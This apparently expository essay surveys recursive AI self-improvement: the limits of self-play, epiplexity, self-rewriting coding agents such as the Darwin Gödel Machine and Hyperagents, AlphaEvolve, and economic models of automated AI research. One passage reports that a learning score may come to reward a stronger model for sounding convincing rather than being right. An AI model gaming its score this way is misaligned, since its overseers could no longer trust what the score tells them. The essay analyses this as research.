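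Chess, like checkers, has a best move in every position, so this process has an optimum to approach. The process reaches a fixed point when the search no longer changes the network's suggestions, and perfect play is one such point.

The quality of the evaluator may not be the only limit on models trained on their own output. KataGo, a Go program trained mainly by self-play, became far stronger than any person, but researchers found that it badly misjudged stones arranged in a large ring. In 2023 an amateur used this weakness to win 14 of 15 games. Players as strong as KataGo hardly ever create such positions, so self-play had given it little practice with them, and even a perfect evaluator does not help with situations that never come up in training.

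### Whether computation can create information

AlphaZero raises a puzzle about where its knowledge came from. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, seems to rule out any gain. Let M be some unknown fact about the world, D a learner's data and Y anything that the learner computes from D without further access to M. Then

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A model that has never seen any evidence about the height of a mountain cannot discover it by training on its own text, however many rounds it completes.

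Kolmogorov complexity leads to much the same conclusion, because it barely rises when a deterministic system improves itself without outside input. By this measure, AlphaZero's finished network contains hardly more information than the program that trained it, apart from any random numbers used in training. Yet it would be odd to say that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty to both theories' assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer, like Alexander's idealised agents, would know how to play chess perfectly from the rules alone, whereas a real learner has to work it out.

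Data can be described by giving a model and then whatever the model fails to predict. A proposed measure called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the length of the model part in the shortest such description, allowing only models that run within a fixed computation budget. The rest of the description is randomness as far as an observer with that budget can tell.

The area under a training curve above its final level gives a rough estimate of how much structure a network has absorbed. Suppose the network's loss falls steadily from 5 bits to 3 bits per word fragment over the first million fragments and then stays there. The excess averages 1 bit per fragment over that million, so the network has absorbed about a million bits of structure. The remaining 3 bits per fragment are noise to this network, although a more powerful one might find a pattern in them.

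Like Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress, epiplexity is low both for repetitive text and for the output of a good random number generator. Computation can raise epiplexity. In the Game of Life, a few rules determine which cells on a grid are on or off at the next step, but running them produces shapes that move and collide in regular ways. An observer who can't simulate every cell can still learn how the shapes behave, and this knowledge may take far more bits to write down than the rules.

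Epiplexity is consistent with the data-processing inequality. The inequality concerns facts about the world that the data contain no information about, while epiplexity concerns consequences of the data that a limited learner has not yet worked out. Zenil and his co-authors illustrate this with a list of 1,024 digits, in which one digit is 1 and the rest are 0. The full list reveals the position of the 1, which is 10 bits of information. A learner that has read half the list has gained 5.5 bits on average, and reading further raises this average towards 10 but never beyond it.

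So there is a limit to what a learner can extract from any fixed set of evidence, but that limit may be very high. A system that proves theorems could keep making discoveries without new data, because a few axioms have endlessly many consequences, while a system doing medical research would soon need experiments. Finzi and colleagues also warn that their measure counts structure whether or not it is useful. For example, a model could learn a great deal about the Game of Life and get no better at anything else.

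### Three conditions for a closed system

Schaul argues in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* that a system with no outside input can master any ability if its feedback is informative and matches what its designers want, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity and computing power.

AlphaZero comes close to meeting all three for chess, since the rules supply the feedback and self-play supplies varied positions. KataGo's blind spot comes from poor coverage. R-Zero gets bad feedback when its majority answer is wrong, and it loses coverage when its questions repeat. A model that simply trains on its own text receives no feedback, and its coverage shrinks as rare cases disappear.

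Schaul focuses on systems whose inputs and outputs are both language, because such a system can use each answer as material for the next question. He calls this "Socratic learning" and thinks it could take a system vastly beyond its initial knowledge, limited only by time and gradual misalignment. His position paper argues for this but doesn't demonstrate it. He suggests building the process from many language games, each with its own scoring method.

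The gradual misalignment he mentions is a severe limit. Each game needs a score that still rewards the right thing after the players have become much better. In chess, checkmate wins the game whether the player is a beginner or AlphaZero. A score for good scientific arguments might work well on a weak model's arguments but reward a stronger model for sounding convincing. If Yi and colleagues' result carries over, the system would still converge, but to whatever the score favours.

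## Agents that rewrite their code and automate AI research

When a model trains on its own output, its weights change, but people still decide how the training works. Some newer systems can also change the method of improvement. Most of these are coding agents, which combine a language model with a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands, edit files and see the results until it finishes a task. Because the scaffold is code, a coding agent can edit its own scaffold.

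In 2025, Maxime Robeyns and colleagues built an early agent that rewrites its own code, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). Each version of SICA takes a set of tests, and the version with the best score so far writes the next one (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). Such a loop can speed up only if agents that score better also make better improvements, and only while useful changes remain.

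### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. The system starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. It keeps this agent and its working descendants in an archive.

In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature, such as a better editing tool, and writes it into a copy of its own code. This copy, the child, then attempts ten programming tasks. The system discards the child if it no longer runs or can no longer edit code. Otherwise the child joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Promising children attempt more tasks.

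The researchers used two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks an agent to change existing Python projects, while Polyglot mostly asks for solutions from scratch in several programming languages. They ran the system for 80 rounds, then compared it with three simpler versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
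| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Parent is always the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In one version of the system, the starting agent made every change, so the agent doing the improving never got better. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. More than half of the gain therefore came from an ordinary search for better scaffolds. The remaining gain suggests that self-improvement helped. Zhang and colleagues also report that progress soon tapered off with the fixed improver but continued in the full system. However, continued progress does not show that improvement was accelerating, and they leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains.

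The archive made a bigger difference than self-improvement. Without it, one bad change handicaps every later agent, and the system made almost no progress. The archive lets the system return to an older agent or build on one that looks worse for now. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

Some evidence suggests that the agents also became better at rewriting themselves. In the full system, 51.3% of children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change. But the figure was also 32.5% when agents rewrote themselves and the system always built on the latest one, so self-improvement seems to have had this effect only with the archive.

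The best score in a long search is likely to be partly luck. The Polyglot figures in the table come from 50 tasks. The best agent solved 38% of those tasks but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%).

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote all the changes, and its weights stayed frozen throughout. The changes helped the agents make better use of what the model could already do. For instance, later agents could replace a single passage instead of a whole file, or make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. Gains of this kind seem likely to run out, because an agent benefits only once from getting a proper editing tool.

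Some of the gains carry over when the model changes. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot had been tested with OpenAI's o3-mini, and it helped less. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. A scaffold that compensates for one model's weaknesses may not help another model much.

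### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that scores well does not necessarily produce descendants that score well. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) argue that a system should choose parents by how well their descendants do. They call an agent and all its descendants a clade, a term borrowed from the biologist Julian Huxley, and their system estimates an agent's promise as the share of tests its clade has passed.

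Suppose agent A passes 6 of its 10 tests, but its two children pass only 3 of 10 each. Agent B passes 5 of 10, and its children pass 6 and 7. A looks like the better parent by its own score, but its clade (A and its children) has passed 12 of 30 tests while B's has passed 18, so the system prefers B. The system also runs tests one at a time, so it can stop testing an unpromising child early, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new agent a whole batch of tests.

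Wang and colleagues tested how well each method of choosing parents predicted the success of an agent's descendants. The correlation was between 0.27 and 0.44 for the methods used by SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine. For the clade method, it was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to whether a system is getting better at improving itself, since they could level off while that ability still grew or rise while it declined.

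The new system scored 56.67% on SWE-bench, while the two older ones scored 53.33% and 50%. If the test had 60 tasks, these scores correspond to 34, 32 and 30 solved tasks, a difference of only a few tasks. The saving in computation is clearer, since the new system used 2.38 times less processor time. SICA is also hard to compare with the others because repeated errors stopped it after it had used 45% of its budget.

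A theorem shows that the system could make the same choices as the original Gödel machine if it knew the true promise of every clade. The theorem assumes that tests are repeatable, only the final agent matters, proofs use none of the budget, and each rewrite uses one unit of it. In practice, the system can only estimate this promise from the descendants produced so far, so the theorem does not guarantee good choices.

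The Huxley-Gödel Machine also leaves the language model unchanged. According to The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision*, it changes how the model operates but not its knowledge. Live-SWE-Agent seems to leave its model unchanged too. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as changing its scaffold, especially its tools, while it works on a task.

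### Rewriting the improver as well

The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its agents, but not the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next change. This limit matters less in programming, where an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at editing code, than in a field like poetry, where learning to write better poems does not teach an agent to rewrite itself.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore combined the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes into a single program, called a hyperagent, that can edit both. They kept the archive from the earlier system. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had.

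They also tried two tasks outside ordinary programming. In one, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward, and the final test asked for a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. These are the median test scores from five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

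| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Before it was adapted by hand, the Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of zero on both tasks. In paper review, the zeros make the progress look larger than it was. The starting agent failed because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from learning how to present an answer. The difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant. The main achievement of hyperagents is that they did not need to be adapted by hand.

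To measure the ability to improve separately, the researchers took improvers from the earlier runs and stopped them from changing. Each had 50 rounds to develop an agent for a new task, which was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original improver typically achieved no gain, and improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine achieved little. Improvers from the hyperagent runs achieved large gains. They had developed methods useful for any task, such as keeping a memory between rounds and tracking which changes had raised performance.

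This is good evidence that a system can improve its own ability to improve. It is much weaker evidence of acceleration, because it mainly compares an improver before and after one period of development. Acceleration would require the improver to keep getting better, and by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further changes. The original improver was also easy to beat, because here too the starting agent's answer format gave it a score of zero. The researchers say that their results don't yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The language models, tasks and tests stayed fixed, as did the method of choosing parents in the main experiments.

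A system may need a memory of which methods worked if its gains are to build on one another. Chen and colleagues cite a study of automated research that found "scientific amnesia", in which a system's behaviour improves from one project to the next but it does not accumulate knowledge of how to do research.

### Loops that reach model training

A better scaffold cannot add to what a frozen model has learned, but gains can reach the model itself if AI systems improve the training of their successors. One example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind reported in 2025. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes.

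DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to optimize a kernel (a low-level program) that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. By the company's own figures, the kernel became 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. AlphaEvolve therefore helped to train later versions of the model it runs on. DeepMind's researchers called such gains moderate and said that the feedback loop for improving AlphaEvolve itself takes months.

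Even an infinitely fast kernel would reduce the training time by only about 5%. A 23% increase in speed cuts a program's running time by about 19%. If this cut the total training time by 1%, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of it.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI research to have "growth spurts" for this reason. Progress may speed up while AI improves one part of training, but then stalls unless AI also starts to improve the rest.

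Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. A program can time a new kernel in moments, but testing a new model architecture may require training a model. The system cards for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fit this pattern, reporting that models generally outperformed people who had between 8 and 40 hours for an optimisation problem but often failed at complex debugging. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI systems optimising algorithms on their own may quickly run into diminishing returns, as many people have observed informally.

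### How research effort becomes progress

Whether AI research can drive itself depends on how much progress more research effort brings. Researchers usually measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves. For example, the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 on one basic measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

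If algorithmic progress has been steady, we can estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In Jones's equation, this ratio equals λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both quantities have roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of about 1. This is the borderline case, in which growth would be exponential if AI systems did all the research and research effort rose in proportion to their efficiency.

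The growth rates of algorithmic progress and research effort are not well known. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5 times a year for the early training of small models to 10 times a year for the whole development process. For research effort, they have estimates of how fast AI companies' staff and the world's stock of AI chips are growing, but no data on how much the companies spend on running AI systems for research.

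Research also needs computing power for experiments. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments. If AI systems supply far more research labour while the number of chips stays the same, the outcome depends on how well labour can replace experiments.

Suppose labour and computing power both start at 1, and AI then multiplies labour by 100. If the two are perfect substitutes and count equally, research effort rises to their average, 50.5. If they are complements, like intelligence and physical resources in the formula 2PI/(P + I), it rises only to 1.98.

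If research labor and computing power are substitutes, better AI keeps adding to research effort, so growth can become singular. If they are complements, research effort levels off unless companies get more chips, and algorithms then improve more and more slowly.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case applies by collecting data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The price of computing power changed a great deal relative to researchers' pay, so they could look at how the companies adjusted their mix of computing power and researchers. If a company uses far more of whichever becomes cheaper, that suggests the two can replace each other.

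They fitted the data in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured computing power directly, it appeared to be a good substitute for labour. When they adjusted it for the size of the leading models, to reflect how many experiments a company could run at that scale, the two appeared to be complements. The adjustment makes sense if researchers can test an idea properly only on a large model, but it matters less if small experiments are a good guide to what works in large models.

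Four companies over eleven years provide too little data to settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and computing power their research teams get. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

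### What the laboratories report

AI companies can observe their own research better than anyone else, but outsiders can rarely check the figures they publish. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its software) in May 2026. It also says that its average engineer merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.

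None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. A model can write most of the code while people still decide what to build, and more lines of code do not necessarily mean more progress. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's, but the result is reason to treat the fourfold estimate with caution. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

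Choosing what to work on may be a bigger obstacle than writing code. Chen and colleagues note that Anthropic's essay on recursive self-improvement describes current systems as good at carrying out research but still dependent on people to decide which problems matter. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its researchers, Claude models released in 2025 did better 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This, too, is the company's own assessment, but it suggests that the gap in judgment is closing, at least for the kinds of decision Anthropic tested.

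OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, which means the share started at 1% or less. The increase shows that OpenAI finds these models much more useful than before, but not how much research they produce, since a company can use a tool more without getting proportionately better results.

Much of the potential benefit may also be lost before it reaches the next model. Work can fail evaluation, wait for human review or need experiments that the company has no capacity to run. Burtsev calls the fraction that gets through "operational closure", and in his model it multiplies the boost from better AI. If the boost would give an R of 2 but only 40% of it gets through, R is 0.8, and the effect of each improvement fades over successive development cycles. A company could therefore strengthen the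 feedback by speeding up review and testing, without changing the model. Closure can be high even when people are involved, provided they assess and adopt the results efficiently.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would speed up even if the number of people and chips stayed the same. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Their condition is

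(return to research) × g × 6.5 > 1,

where g is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of capability. The number 6.5 comes from past data on how capability rises with computing power. It implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

With a return of 1, those 4.5 points have to at least double research effort, which requires g to be about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

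To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of that period and accept Anthropic's fourfold figure for the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have multiplied productivity by more than nine. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

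This conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If research effort triples every year, their formula gives these thresholds for other published rates:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

If efficiency grows tenfold each year, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. That growth rate is a recent estimate for the whole development process, so it cannot simply be dismissed.

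However, the 9% is probably much too high. It falls to about 4% with a twofold gain, the top of METR's survey range. The 9% also counts only human labour, but research effort includes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one third on that basis, a fourfold gain in its productivity raises total research effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point, which is below every threshold in the table.

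The paper's other way of estimating g supports the same conclusion. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems by a factor that older studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. Even with the higher factor, companies would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running AI systems to reach the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is still low, though they have no data on it and OpenAI's figure suggests it is rising fast.

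An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If each of the first eight points raised productivity by 4% and each of the last eight by 14%, productivity would still rise about fourfold overall, but the latest gains would be close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow as models improve, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

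Even if the condition is met, the acceleration may not last. One reason is that better algorithms may need more computing power to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more. Capability would then stop rising until companies obtained more chips, however good their algorithms became.

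Progress could also accelerate in AI research but not in most other work. The feedback loop requires only the skills that make AI research faster, which may be mainly skills whose results a computer can check, such as writing efficient code. A system could improve rapidly at those without becoming much better at tasks where data are scarce or success is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could still spread to other work, for instance if a narrow system discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

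In August 2025, METR published forecasts of whether effective compute, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave it 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. These forecasts are compatible, because AI could take over all of the research without making it much faster. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, or experiments have to wait for chips, progress at a fully automated laboratory could still slow down.

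In practice, the number of chips grows, because more capable AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. The calculation leaves out this economic feedback, which could sustain an acceleration even if better algorithms alone could not. The feedback is slower than improving algorithms, because companies have to raise money and build data centres. Local opposition can cause further delays, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.
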